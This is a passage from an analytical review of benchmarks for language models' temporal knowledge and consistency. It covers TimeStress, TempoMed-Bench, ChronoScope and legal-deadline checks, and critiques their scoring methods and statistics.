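| 83% | 15.5% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.03% |
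| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 44.3% |

A model that wins 99% of comparisons would therefore be robust on almost no facts. A model would have to win 99.65% of comparisons to be robust on 6% of facts at a single precision.

The number of comparisons also varies from fact to fact. A four-year term has a window of about 40 years, which allows fewer than 200 comparisons. A 20-year reign has a window of about 200 years, with at most 21 correct and 180 incorrect dates, which allows up to 3,780. A model could easily be robust on more of the short facts without knowing them any better.

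As with ParaRel's relations, strict scores from different tests are not comparable. *VAR-MATH* (2025), a mathematics test, gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version of it. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would pass 77% of the five-version problems in VAR-MATH but almost none of the facts in TimeStress, each of which requires many more correct answers.

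Treating the 814 comparisons as independent is only an approximation, because they reuse the same 85 probabilities. A model wins all of them exactly when its lowest probability for a correct date is above its highest for an incorrect date. If a single incorrect date has a higher probability than every correct one, the model loses 11 comparisons, which leaves W at 98.6% and R at zero.

Consider a smaller case with two correct and three incorrect dates, which make six comparisons. If the five dates are ranked by random probabilities, the two correct dates are equally likely to take any of ten pairs of places, and only the top two places give a perfect score. The chance of a perfect score by guessing is therefore 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 64 if the six comparisons were independent coin tosses.

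A model's accuracy also varies from fact to fact. If each comparison independently had an 83% chance of being correct, we would expect no robust facts, yet some models had a few. This would happen if a model got nearly every comparison right on some facts and little more than half right on others.

The same dependence affects margins of error. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives models many variants of each question and uses a statistical model that allows for correlation between answers to the same question. For TimeStress, the relevant sample size is likewise the 2,003 facts, so a robustness score of 6% has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

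### Errors on distant dates

Most people who know roughly when Obama was president would hesitate over 2008 but not 1980. To see whether models behave the same way, Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model got more than 95% of comparisons right, but not all. They measured how far each wrongly preferred date was from the middle of the validity period, in multiples of the period's length. For Obama's eight years, a distance of 1 is January 2005 and a distance of 3 is January 1989.

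Of the incorrect dates that beat a correct one, 28% were at a distance of 1 or more, 9% at 3 or more, and 5% at 4 or more. When the researchers presented the text as a chat message and reply, the figures were 34%, 12% and 7%. They conclude that the weakness is inherent to current models, because it persisted even for facts with a win rate of 99%.

These percentages are shares of the errors, and there are far more distant dates than close ones. Dates at a distance of 1 or more make up at least 80% of the incorrect dates in the sampling window, but only 28% of the errors. Models are therefore much less likely to fail on a given distant date than on a close one, although a strict score penalises both failures equally.

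Some of the distant dates also produce questions with no right answer. One sample statement asks for Alexander Graham Bell's citizenship in July 1734, more than a century before his birth. Another asks who was in Metallica in 1971, ten years before the band formed. The model may still rate the usual answer as the most likely continuation because no other answer fits. The test gives it no way to reject the question.

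### From years to days

If Obama was president throughout 2011, he was president on 15 November 2011. Khodja and colleagues tested whether a model that was robust on a fact at one date precision, such as a year, was also robust on it at another, such as a day. The five most robust models failed this test in 38% of cases on average. Wallat and colleagues ran eight tests of temporal robustness on six other models and also found them especially sensitive to the precision of a date.

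Explaining in the prompt how years, months and days relate raised the success rate in plain text from 62% to 68%, about the same as the chat format achieved without the explanation.

The 38% figure averages over both directions, but logic requires consistency in only one. A fact that holds for all of 2011 must hold on any day that year, but a fact that holds on one day may not hold all year. A model that passes the test with days and fails it with years is therefore not logically inconsistent.

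Failures in the logical direction could also be a side effect of the strict scoring. Switching from years to days adds about 814 comparisons, and losing any one of them counts as failing to carry the fact over. If the results were independent, a model that wins 99.9% of comparisons would fail more than half the time, even if date precision made no difference to it. The study has no baseline for such failures. GPT-4o wrote four wordings of each question, but the researchers used only one. Repeating the test with a second wording at the same precision would show how many failures are unrelated to precision.

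### Probabilities and written answers

TimeStress compares one answer under two dates, whereas a model that writes a reply has to choose between several answers under one date. A model can therefore pass the TimeStress comparison and still write the wrong answer, or fail it and write the right one. The percentages in the invented example below are the probabilities that two models give to Obama and to his predecessor, George W. Bush.

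| Model | Obama in 2011 | Bush in 2011 | Obama in 2005 | Bush in 2005 | Comparison for Obama | Most likely answers, 2011 and 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 1% | 80% | Won | Bush, Bush |
| B | 40% | 5% | 45% | 50% | Lost | Obama, Bush |

Model A wins the comparison because the correct date makes Obama more probable, but it would still name Bush for 2011. Model B would answer both questions correctly. It loses because, for 2011, much of its probability goes to other ways of starting a reply, such as "The president was".

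*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) uses a stricter test with two contexts and two answers, and gives full marks only if each answer is more probable in its own context than in the other. Model A would still get full marks, since it gives Bush a higher probability in 2005 than in 2011. Only comparing Obama with Bush under the same date would reveal its mistake.

Khodja and colleagues chose probabilities because some questions have several right answers, and a model writing freely might give one that the test doesn't expect. They acknowledge that probabilities don't fully capture written answers, but say that the two correlate reasonably well. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024), one of the studies they cite for this, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the option whose text a model gave the highest probability matched the option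 in its written answer between 23.9% and 71.6% of the time, depending on the model. Multiple-choice tests compare several answers to one question, so these figures don't show how far TimeStress results would differ from written answers.

A model can also rank an answer first without writing it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 undated questions to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a classifier to judge answers from the model's internal states. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in its 1,000 samples. TimeStress uses output probabilities instead of internal states, but its results also describe what a model associates with a date, which may be more than the model would write in an answer.

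*ChroKnowledge* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested models' knowledge of yearly facts in three formats. Scores for recent years fell when models had to write the answer, but held up better when they chose from four options or judged a statement true or false. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, because the researchers filled missing years with the previous entry. In the paper's example, this would keep Ronaldo at Manchester United until 2017, although he left for Real Madrid in 2009.

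### Medical guidelines, year by year

Medical advice changes too. In 2021, a Spanish guideline on rectal cancer reserved "watch and wait" (monitoring patients instead of operating once the tumour seems to have gone) for clinical trials and selected patients. Under the 2025 version, doctors should present it as an option. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* uses such changes to build TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offers the newer advice, the older advice, two wrong alternatives and "I do not know".

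The researchers asked each question twice, once with the year of the newer guideline and once with the year of the older one. GPT-5 was right 79.7% of the time for the newer guideline and 37.7% for the older one. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% and 27.4%. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. GPT-5's two scores imply that it answered both versions correctly for between 17.4% and 37.7% of the questions. Search tools raised its score on older guidelines to 51.9% at best.

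In a second test, the researchers moved the date one year at a time, much as *Time as Structure* does with legal dates. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the model agreed with a statement according to the most recent guideline on or before that year. They tested both the newer and the older advice, so each topic produced 54 answers (2 × 27). They used only topics with exactly two versions of the guideline, so the advice should change once.

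Suppose the update came in 2020. The table shows the scores for several response patterns, assuming that the two pieces of advice never apply in the same year and that the advice changes at most once, from older to newer.

| Pattern | Changes of answer | Right answers | Can all be true together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in 2020 | 2 | 54 of 54 | Yes |
| Switches in 2015 | 2 | 44 of 54 | Yes |
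| Only knows the latest | 0 | 14 of 54 | Yes |
| Only knows the earlier advice | 0 | 40 of 54 | Yes |
| Agrees with everything | 0 | 27 of 54 | No |

A model that has learned only the latest advice accepts the new statement and rejects the old one in every year. Its answers never contradict each other, but they are wrong for all 20 years before the update. ChronoScope tests for this present-day default in conversations. A metric that rewarded identical answers in neighbouring years would give this model 100% and the perfect model only 96%, because the perfect model has to change its answer to each statement once.

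A model that agrees with every statement looks just as stable, but it contradicts itself every year by accepting both conflicting pieces of advice. Comparing its answers across years would not reveal this, nor would asking about only one of the two statements.

The paper's percentages for the five models all correspond to whole numbers out of 55 topics:

| Pattern | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | MedGemma 4B |
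|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at the right time | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches at the wrong time | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only knows the latest | 7 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Only knows the earlier advice | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Agrees with everything | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 29 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| None of these ("inconsistency") | 43 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 19 |

Ranking the models from lowest to highest "inconsistency" would put the least informative one first. Google's small medical model, MedGemma 4B, had the lowest inconsistency, mainly because it agreed with both statements throughout on 29 topics. GPT-5 had the highest, but it also switched at the right time most often.

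The "inconsistency" row may also overstate how erratic the models are. A model must give 54 suitable answers to match any pattern, so one that gave each suitable answer 95% of the time, independently, would match the whole pattern only 6% of the time. More seriously, the ideal pattern requires the model to agree with the older advice in every year before the update, including years before that advice existed. If the first guideline appeared in 2010, a model that answered "no" or "I do not know" for earlier years would be right but would fit none of the named patterns.

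Chance may have affected GPT-5's answers more than the other models'. The researchers set every model except GPT-5 to choose its most probable words, which makes answers nearly repeatable. Some of GPT-5's changes from year to year could therefore also appear if it were asked about the same year twice. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning about patient records, runs each case several times and reports how often all the verdicts agree, whether or not they are right. Similarly repeating the questions for each guideline year would show how much of GPT-5's variation comes from the date.

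## Keeping the year through a conversation: ChronoScope

Every question in TempoMed-Bench includes its year, but in conversation people usually give a year once and then leave it out. Someone who asks "Who was Britain's prime minister in 2012?" and then "Who was the deputy?" still means 2012. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tests whether language models keep to the year in such exchanges. Its dataset, ChronoScope, has 1,469,628 chains of 2 to 11 questions. The first question in a chain includes a year, and later ones may leave it out, change it or apply it to another subject. When a model shows the present-day default in these conversations, giving today's fact for an earlier year, the researchers call it drift.

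### How the chains are built

Atri and colleagues started from copies of Wikidata made in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They listed the facts that held on each of a series of dates, kept one value for each subject and relation, and used fixed templates to turn the facts into questions. They also stored the 2025 answer to each question where Wikidata had one.

There are 11 types of chain. The four in the table always have two questions, and together they make up 85% of the dataset.

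| Type | Share | First question | Follow-up | Gold answer to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 38% | Which organization did Jaakko Astola work for in 2022? | Which organization was it a member of? | Academia Europaea |
| Carryover with "then" or "at the time" | 22% | In 2022, which country was Ishimsky District in? | Where was it located administratively at the time? | Tyumen Oblast |
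| Scope switch | 16% | Where did Sang-Hun Jeong work in 2014? | What about in 2005: who employed them? | Korea Basic Science Institute |
| Cross-entity | 10% | In 2022, what type of thing was Jelemek? | And for Neuforweiler, how would you categorize it at the time? | Neighborhood |

Most of the longer chains consist of questions about one subject in several different years, how many different values a fact had in a period, or whether a fact held throughout an interval. One chain covers which regional body the Yemen Football Association belonged to in 1978, 1980, 2009 and 2016.

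Many follow-up questions have answers that don't depend on the year. A model that no longer took 2022 into account would still place Ishimsky District in Tyumen Oblast, so a correct answer there isn't evidence that the model was still using the year. Only questions whose answers have changed since then can provide that evidence, and the paper reports drift on those questions but not accuracy.

The paper prints only ten chains as examples, and three of them have faults. Two have impossible gold answers. One of these has a question about which party Carlo Graaff belonged to in 2022, followed by the same question about Horst Achilles. The gold answer to both is the Nazi Party, which the Allies abolished in 1945. Graaff later sat in the West German parliament as a Free Democrat and died in 1975. ChronoScope treats a fact with no recorded end date as still true, which probably explains the error.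 In the other, the gold answers place Knatten, in Norway, in the municipality of Indre Fosen in 2018 and in Holmestrand, more than 400 km away, in 2020. The third is the Astola chain, where "it" seems to mean his employer, but Academia Europaea elects individual scholars, so the gold answer must be about Astola himself.

### Four scores

Atri and colleagues don't score the first answer in a chain, because the first question states the year outright. They calculate four scores from the rest:

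- Turn accuracy = (right answers) ÷ (all scored answers).
- Final-turn accuracy = (chains whose last answer is right) ÷ (all chains).
- Whole-chain accuracy = (chains whose scored answers are all right) ÷ (all chains).
- Drift = (answers that give the 2025 fact) ÷ (answers to questions for which the 2025 fact differs from the gold answer).

Turn accuracy is a factual score and whole-chain accuracy is a joint score, but none of the listed metrics measures consistency alone. The table shows what they do not capture, using an invented chain that asks who was president of the United States in 2010, who was vice-president then, and who was secretary of state.

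| Answers | Turn accuracy | Final answer | Whole chain | Drift | All true at one date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, Biden, Clinton | 2 of 2 | Right | Pass | 0 of 2 | Yes, 2010 |
| Bush, Cheney, Rice | 0 of 2 | Wrong | Fail | 0 of 2 | Yes, 2006 |
| Trump, Vance, Rubio | 0 of 2 | Wrong | Fail | 2 of 2 | Yes, 2025 |
| Obama, Vance, Rubio | 0 of 2 | Wrong | Fail | 2 of 2 | No |
| Obama, Vance, Clinton | 1 of 2 | Right | Fail | 1 of 2 | No |

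The second and third sets of answers are wrong but consistent, because each describes a real administration from another year. The fourth mixes two administrations, yet its scores are identical to those of the third. To tell the third and fourth apart, a tester would have to include the unscored first answer and check whether all three answers are true on any single date. The tester could do this with the dated lists of facts behind ChronoScope.

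A two-question chain has only one scored answer, so turn, final-turn and whole-chain accuracy are equal. These chains make up 85% of the dataset, and for them even whole-chain accuracy doesn't compare one answer with another.

### Three kinds of history

Each model answered in three settings: with the earlier questions and their gold answers (gold history), with the earlier questions and its own answers (own history), and with only the current question. The instructions were to keep to any time period set earlier unless a question explicitly changed it, and to give only the answer.

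| Model | Setting | Turn accuracy | Final turn | Whole chain | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gold history | 44.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% | 16.3% |
| | Own history | 29.4% | 35.3% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| | Question alone | 19.2% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Gold history | 32.3% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| | Own history | 18.8% | 22.6% | 0.8% | 28.4% |
| | Question alone | 11.4% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 34.6% |
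| DeepSeek-V3 | Gold history | 24.7% | 27.6% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| | Own history | 20.4% | 29.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| | Question alone | 4.0% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gold history | 30.6% | 38.7% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| | Own history | 18.8% | 28.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| | Question alone | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

All nine models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Atri and colleagues also sampled chains by type and length, so the scores reflect a different mix of chains from the full dataset. With gold history, GPT-4 got the last answer right but an earlier one wrong in 51.6 − 6.1 = 45.5% of chains. That can happen only in chains of three or more questions, so at least 45.5% of the sampled chains were that long, compared with about 15% of the full dataset.

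Low scores were almost inevitable when models were given the question alone. A follow-up such as "Where did they work?" names neither the person nor the year. Other follow-ups name their subject but not the year, so answering for the present is reasonable. This explains some of GPT-4's 29.2% drift in this setting.

A more useful control would be to ask the follow-up in full, for example "Where did Christoph Bauer work in 2022?" Atri and colleagues conclude that models have the right knowledge but fail to retain the year, but without that control, a wrong answer could equally come from missing knowledge. They also state that models do well when a question repeats the year, though their results by question type suggest otherwise. With gold history, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 40.9% of carryover follow-ups, which rely on the year given earlier, and only 2.7% of scope-switch follow-ups, which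 state the new year. The switch questions may concern more obscure facts. The model may also have repeated the first answer, which was in the conversation, and if that answer was still true in 2025, the test would have counted the repetition as drift.

### Errors in a model's own history

All nine models had lower turn accuracy with their own history than with gold history. Atri and colleagues infer that a single early mistake spoils the rest of the chain, citing whole-chain accuracies of 1.5% or less. But as with TimeStress, whole-chain accuracy can be this low even if mistakes are independent. If GPT-4's mistakes were independent, its turn accuracy would imply that it gets 8.6% of three-turn chains entirely right with gold history and 2.5% with its own. For four-turn chains, the figures would be 3.8% and 0.7%. Its reported whole-chain accuracies, 6.1% and 1.5%, fall between these values.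 A better test of whether errors spread would compare a model's accuracy after a wrong answer with its accuracy after a right one on similar questions.

Both settings keep the first question and its year in the prompt. They differ only in whether the earlier answers are gold or the model's own. A gold answer can also be the correct answer to a later question. Elsayed Zahran, another of ChronoScope's subjects, worked at the University of Miami in both 2011 and 2013, so a model that copies the gold answer for 2011 is also right about 2013. The gap between the settings therefore combines the harm from wrong answers with the help from right ones. Showing the earlier questions without any answers would separate the two. The samples may also differ, since Qwen2.5 7B answered 100,000 chains with gold history but 20,000 with its own.

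When the conversation history contained their own earlier answers, the open-weight models made more mistakes but drifted to present-day answers less often. DeepSeek-V3's drift fell from 8.1% to 0.8%, so drift can't explain its additional errors. GPT-4's drift rose from 16.3% to 21.5%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the harm from earlier errors more directly. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They controlled the share of errors in the history by replacing the models' earlier answers with invented ones. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the history was wrong. Large models were affected too. DeepSeek-V3 was almost perfect after an error-free history but got worse as the researchers added errors. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that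 reasoned before answering stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

ChronoScope told models not to explain their answers, so models that reason before answering might be hurt much less by their own mistakes. The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a 2026 paper on similar step-by-step tasks, reports that models could still track a counter that rose by one each turn under conditions where they failed to keep a running total. A fixed year should be even easier to carry forward, though the facts that go with it may not be.

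### Longer chains

When GPT-4 was given the correct answers to earlier questions (gold history), its accuracy on the final question was 51.8% in chains of two questions, 54.8% in chains of four and 49.8% in chains of six. When it was given its own earlier answers instead, its accuracy fell from 35.2% in chains of two to 28.1% in chains of four and 12.1% in chains of five. Atri and colleagues suggest that correct answers reinforce the year, up to a point, while a model's own errors accumulate.

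The type of question also changes with chain length. Chains of two are mostly carryovers and switches, many chains of four or five involve counts and intervals, and all chains of more than six follow one subject through the years. Counting someone's employers is easy if the gold history has just listed them. Comparing chain lengths within one question type would be a fairer test.

Some of the published figures also conflict. For Qwen2.5 7B with gold history, final-turn accuracy on two-question chains is 48.1% in one table and 19% in another. GPT-4's overall final-turn accuracy with its own history is 35.3%, slightly above its score at every length listed. Unless GPT-4 did much better on chains too long to appear in the table, nearly all the chains would have to be two questions long. But then whole-chain accuracy would also be about 35%, and the paper reports 1.5%. The results by length and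 the overall results can't come from the same answers, so it is uncertain how much chain length affects accuracy.

### Rewording the questions

To check whether the fixed templates caused the errors, Atri and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the questions in 10,000 chains. With gold history, GPT-4's turn accuracy went from 43.8% to 44.0% and its drift from 16.8% to 17.0%. The other models' accuracy also barely changed, but drift rose for some of them, from 13.6% to 20.1% for Qwen3 4B and from 18.2% to 22.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

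The templates therefore don't cause the drift, although wording does affect its rate. As with deviation in TEMP-ReCon, stable accuracy doesn't mean that the models gave the same answers to both versions, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

### Does scale cause drift?

With gold history, drift ranged from 2.2% to 8.4% for the six open-weight models and from 16.3% to 22.6% for the three proprietary ones. The paper's text gives a range of about 2% to 8% for all models, which fits only the open-weight ones. Atri and colleagues describe a "scale-drift paradox", in which larger models encode present-day facts more strongly, making those facts harder to override.

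The comparisons between individual models are poor evidence for this. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than GPT-4 but drifted more in all three settings. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as Mistral 7B, yet it drifted slightly less (8.1% against 8.4%). On the original versions of the 10,000 chains chosen for rewording, Mistral 7B drifted 19.4% of the time, more than GPT-4.

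Drift also depends on how many present-day facts a model has learned, because it can't give a fact it never learned. Suppose one model has learned the 2025 fact for 20% of the eligible questions and wrongly gives it for 8%, while another has learned it for 60% and wrongly gives it for 18%. The second model has more than twice the drift, but it wrongly gives only 30% of the present-day facts it has learned, compared with 40% for the first. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that larger Qwen models matched up-to-date facts more often than smaller ones, so the larger models would have more facts to drift to even if they were no worse at keeping the year.

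*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in studying the opposite error, in which a model asked who holds a post now ranks a former holder above the current one. It counts a case only if the model gives the newer name a high enough probability when the question includes a suitable date. Of 8,746 changes of office-holder, 28.2% passed this filter for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 66.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, so raw error rates for the two would partly reflect how many of the newer names each had learned. The equivalent for ChronoScope would be to ask each question about 2025 first and calculate drift only where the model answers correctly.

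Atri and colleagues also call drift the dominant error. Qwen2.5 7B drifted on 4.2% of the eligible questions with gold history. Drift could account for most of its errors on those questions only if it answered more than 91.6% of them correctly, but its overall turn accuracy was 30.6%. GPT-4 would have needed to answer more than 67.4% correctly, but its turn accuracy was 44.1%.

The count may miss some drift because a model may default to a year other than 2025. Hossain and colleagues found that four models without chat training gave the former office-holder a higher probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of undated questions. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated which year models treat as the present, both by asking them and from the verb tense they choose after a date. For chat-trained models, both estimates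 fell within a year of the end of the training data. A model whose data end in 2023 may answer a question about 2010 with the office-holder of 2023. If that person has since left office, ChronoScope records an ordinary error, although the model has still drifted to a later office-holder. Comparing each wrong answer with every later entry in the timeline, not just the 2025 entry, would catch these cases.

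## Legal deadlines: checking consistency without the right answer

Checks that don't need known correct answers are especially useful in law, where someone would otherwise have to find the key dates in a long judgment and work out the deadline from them. *Time as Structure* includes one such check. The researchers ask a model six linked questions about one claim in a British employment tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, and look for answers that can't all be true.

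### Six questions about one claim

When these cases arose, a dismissed worker usually had three months minus one day to file a claim. *Employment tribunal time limits*, by Acas, gives the example of a limit that starts on 1 May and ends on 31 July. Before filing, workers normally have to contact Acas, the public body that tries to settle such disputes without a tribunal. The time limit pauses from that contact until Acas issues a certificate.

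The six questions ask for the filing date (p), the deadline (d), the last date on which the claim could have been in time (ℓ), the verdict (v), the number of days late (δ) and whether the worker complied with the time limit (c). Four constraints link the answers:

- **K1:** the last permitted date is the deadline, so ℓ = d.
- **K2:** the number of days late is the filing date minus the deadline, so δ = p − d.
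- **K3:** the verdict is "in time" exactly when the number of days late is zero or less, so v = in time ⇔ δ ≤ 0.
- **K5:** the worker complied exactly when the verdict is "in time", so c = yes ⇔ v = in time.

A fifth rule compares the verdict with the filing date and the last permitted date. It follows from K1 through K3, so the researchers leave it out of the count. K5 addresses the same point as the verdict in different words, so if a model breaks only K5, the wording is probably the cause.

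In an invented case, a worker's job ended on 1 May 2025. She contacted Acas on 10 June, received her certificate on 8 July and filed her claim on 12 September. The limit of three months minus a day would have ended on 31 July, but the pause added 28 days, so the deadline was 28 August and her claim was 15 days late. The table shows three sets of answers, all with the right filing date.

| Answers | Deadline | Last permitted date | Days late | Verdict | Complied? | Broken constraint |
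|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 28 August | 28 August | 15 | Late | No | None |
| Forgets the pause once | 28 August | 28 August | 43 | Late | No | K2 |
| Uses the 2026 limit | 28 November | 28 November | −77 | In time | Yes | None |

In the second row, the model reached the right verdict, but it gave 28 August as the deadline and then counted 43 days to 12 September, which is the count from 31 July. A reader can catch this inconsistency without knowing the law, because 28 August to 12 September is only 15 days.

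The third row breaks no constraint, but everything except the filing date is wrong. The limit for most claims rose from three months to six for events on or after 1 October 2026, according to *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a trade union notice from CWU Eastern No5 Branch. The correct limit therefore depends on the date of the event, and applying the six-month limit to a 2025 dismissal is an example of the present-day default.

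The constraints also depend on how the questions define their terms. K2 requires the answer for an early claim to be a negative number, so a model that answered "0 days late" would break K2 without contradicting itself. K3 holds only if "in time" excludes extensions. A tribunal can accept a late unfair-dismissal claim if filing on time was not reasonably practicable, so a model could reasonably answer both "15 days late" and "in time".

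### Separate questions and a single prompt

The seven test cases come from six appeal judgments from 2025 and 2026, one of which counts twice because it falls under two statutes. The researchers asked each of the six questions in a separate session, then repeated the test with all six in one prompt. They used OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and two small open models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

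| Model | Setting | Contradictory cases | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | Separate | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| | One prompt | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Separate | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| | One prompt | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| | One prompt | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The totals differ because the researchers counted contradictions only in cases where they could read all six answers, but counted every verdict they could read. The unreadable answers were all in three cases, at least two of them hard, so the smaller totals probably cover easier cases.

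When gpt-5.4 answered the questions separately, its verdict always agreed with its count of days late. All four contradictory cases broke K2, and two of them also broke K1. This would happen if the model worked out the deadline separately in each session and got different results, as in the second row of the invented example. In a single prompt, it can work out the deadline once and reuse it, whether or not that deadline is right.

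Combining the questions didn't help Llama in the same way. Its output included both dates, but it still got the subtraction wrong in all six cases, although its answer on compliance always matched its verdict.

Even gpt-5.4 can contradict itself within a single reply. In another experiment, the researchers asked models to give a deadline, the arithmetic and a verdict on whether the claim was in time, all in one reply. The verdict contradicted the arithmetic in two of gpt-5.4's seven replies, and in six of 21 replies across gpt-5.4 and two smaller OpenAI models. In all six, the arithmetic showed that the claim was late, but the model judged it to be in time.

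### What seven cases can show

Four of gpt-5.4's cases went from contradictory to consistent when the questions shared a prompt, and none went the other way. If sharing a prompt made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Gemma showed the same pattern, but this strengthens the evidence only a little because both models answered questions about the same judgments.

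The evidence on accuracy is weaker. gpt-5.4 got only one fewer verdict right, and Gemma's two scores cover slightly different sets of cases. The results show that contradictions can disappear without any gain in accuracy, but not that a single prompt makes verdicts worse in general.

The paper doesn't report how many cases had all six answers right, but that number could even have risen with the single prompt. With separate questions, gpt-5.4 could have had all six right in at most three cases, because its answers in the other four were contradictory. With the single prompt, the maximum was four, the number of cases where its verdict was right.

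Seven cases are also too few to estimate precisely how often contradictions happen. Four out of seven is compatible with a true rate from 18% to 90%, and none out of seven with a rate of up to 41%. The researchers treat their results as a catalogue of the ways models fail, not as an estimate of how often they do. Published appeals are not a random sample of disputes, and only one of the seven concerned a claim filed in time. A program that always answered "late" would have got at least five of the seven verdicts right, as many as gpt-5.4 did at its best.

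Checks that don't need an answer key are easier to run on a larger scale. The researchers also took 190 pairs of legal events from an existing benchmark and asked about the order of each pair in both directions, much as in TempEvalQA-Bi. Exactly one direction could be true, but one model gave the same answer to both questions in 32% of pairs and another did so in 52%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

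### Moving the dismissal date

In another test, the researchers shifted the date of the dismissal, or of whatever other event started the time limit, one day at a time, covering 30 days on either side of the point where the correct verdict changes. That gave 61 versions of each case, or 427 in all. They moved earlier dates in the story by the same amount and left the filing and conciliation dates unchanged.

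A first attempt changed only the date, which left some judgments with a dismissal letter from the wrong month. The models answered questions about these self-contradictory texts without pointing out the problem.

An earlier dismissal means an earlier deadline, so as the dismissal moves back in time, the verdict should flip only once per sweep, from timely to late. That makes seven flips across the seven sweeps. Asked directly, Gemma flipped 68 times and Llama 117 times, while coin tosses would produce about 210 flips. On average, Gemma kept the same verdict for about six versions in a row and Llama for three or four, compared with about 30 for a perfect model. Gemma flipped exactly once in only one of its seven sweeps, and Llama in none.

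More than one flip in a sweep is a contradiction, whatever the true deadline is. But a model that always answered "timely" would never flip, and it would be right on 217 of the 427 versions (50.8%). A model that set every deadline ten days too late would flip once per sweep and give ten wrong verdicts each time. Gemma was right on 64.6% of versions and Llama on 60.2%, so both were more accurate than a model that always answered "timely", despite their many flips.

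The sweep doesn't include gpt-5.4. It also provides less evidence than 427 separate cases would, because a model that misreads a judgment is likely to make the same mistake in most of that judgment's 61 versions.

### Consistent answers from the wrong event

In the researchers' own system, a language model extracts the dated facts from a judgment, and a program they call the engine calculates the deadline. The engine is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. It derives all the other answers from the deadline. The last permitted date is a copy of the deadline, the number of days late is calculated by subtraction, and the verdict depends on the sign of that number. The engine's answers therefore cannot break K1, K2, K3 or K5, so the six-question check cannot be used to tell whether the engine is right.

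The engine can still count from the wrong event. In one case, it counted from the end of a period of harassment, 206 days before the date the tribunal used. It also treated an internal complaint as the claim itself, which made the filing date 239 days too early. Its verdict was right only because the two errors largely cancelled out.

Choosing the event can also require legal judgment. In this case, the appeal court said the tribunal was entitled to make the choice it did, which leaves room for other views. When the researchers questioned four models directly, all four answers differed from the tribunal's by the same 206 days. Agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that they found the right event.

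The combined system can contradict itself across a sweep, because the language model reads each version separately and may pick a different event. With Gemma extracting the facts, the verdict flipped 24 times. This is not directly comparable with the 68 flips for Gemma alone, because the system declined to answer a third of the versions, which left fewer chances for a flip.

The combined system was right on 90.2% of the versions that both it and Gemma alone answered, while Gemma alone was right on 61.2%. If unanswered versions count as wrong, the system scores 60.4%, below Gemma's 64.6%. The system was right 98.3% of the time when it started from the correct date and 53.8% when it didn't, which is close to guessing.

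The engine also produced the gold answers for the sweep, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake in its version of the law. The evidence on that point comes from the real cases, where the engine matched the tribunal's verdict in six of seven when given facts that people had checked.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Questions about the future have no known answers until the events happen. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked models what the men's 100-metre world record would be by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. A record time can only fall or stay the same. If a model forecasts 9.54 seconds by 2028 and 9.56 by 2032, at least one forecast must be wrong, although nobody can yet say which.

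The researchers used 50 such series, including the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by each year. Their score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow. It runs from 0 for the right order to 1 for a complete reversal. GPT-3.5-turbo scored above 0.2, which they call a strong violation, on 42% of the series, and GPT-4 did so on 16%. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years in an otherwise correct series gives a score of only 0.05, so the 0.2 threshold misses some series whose forecasts can't all be true.

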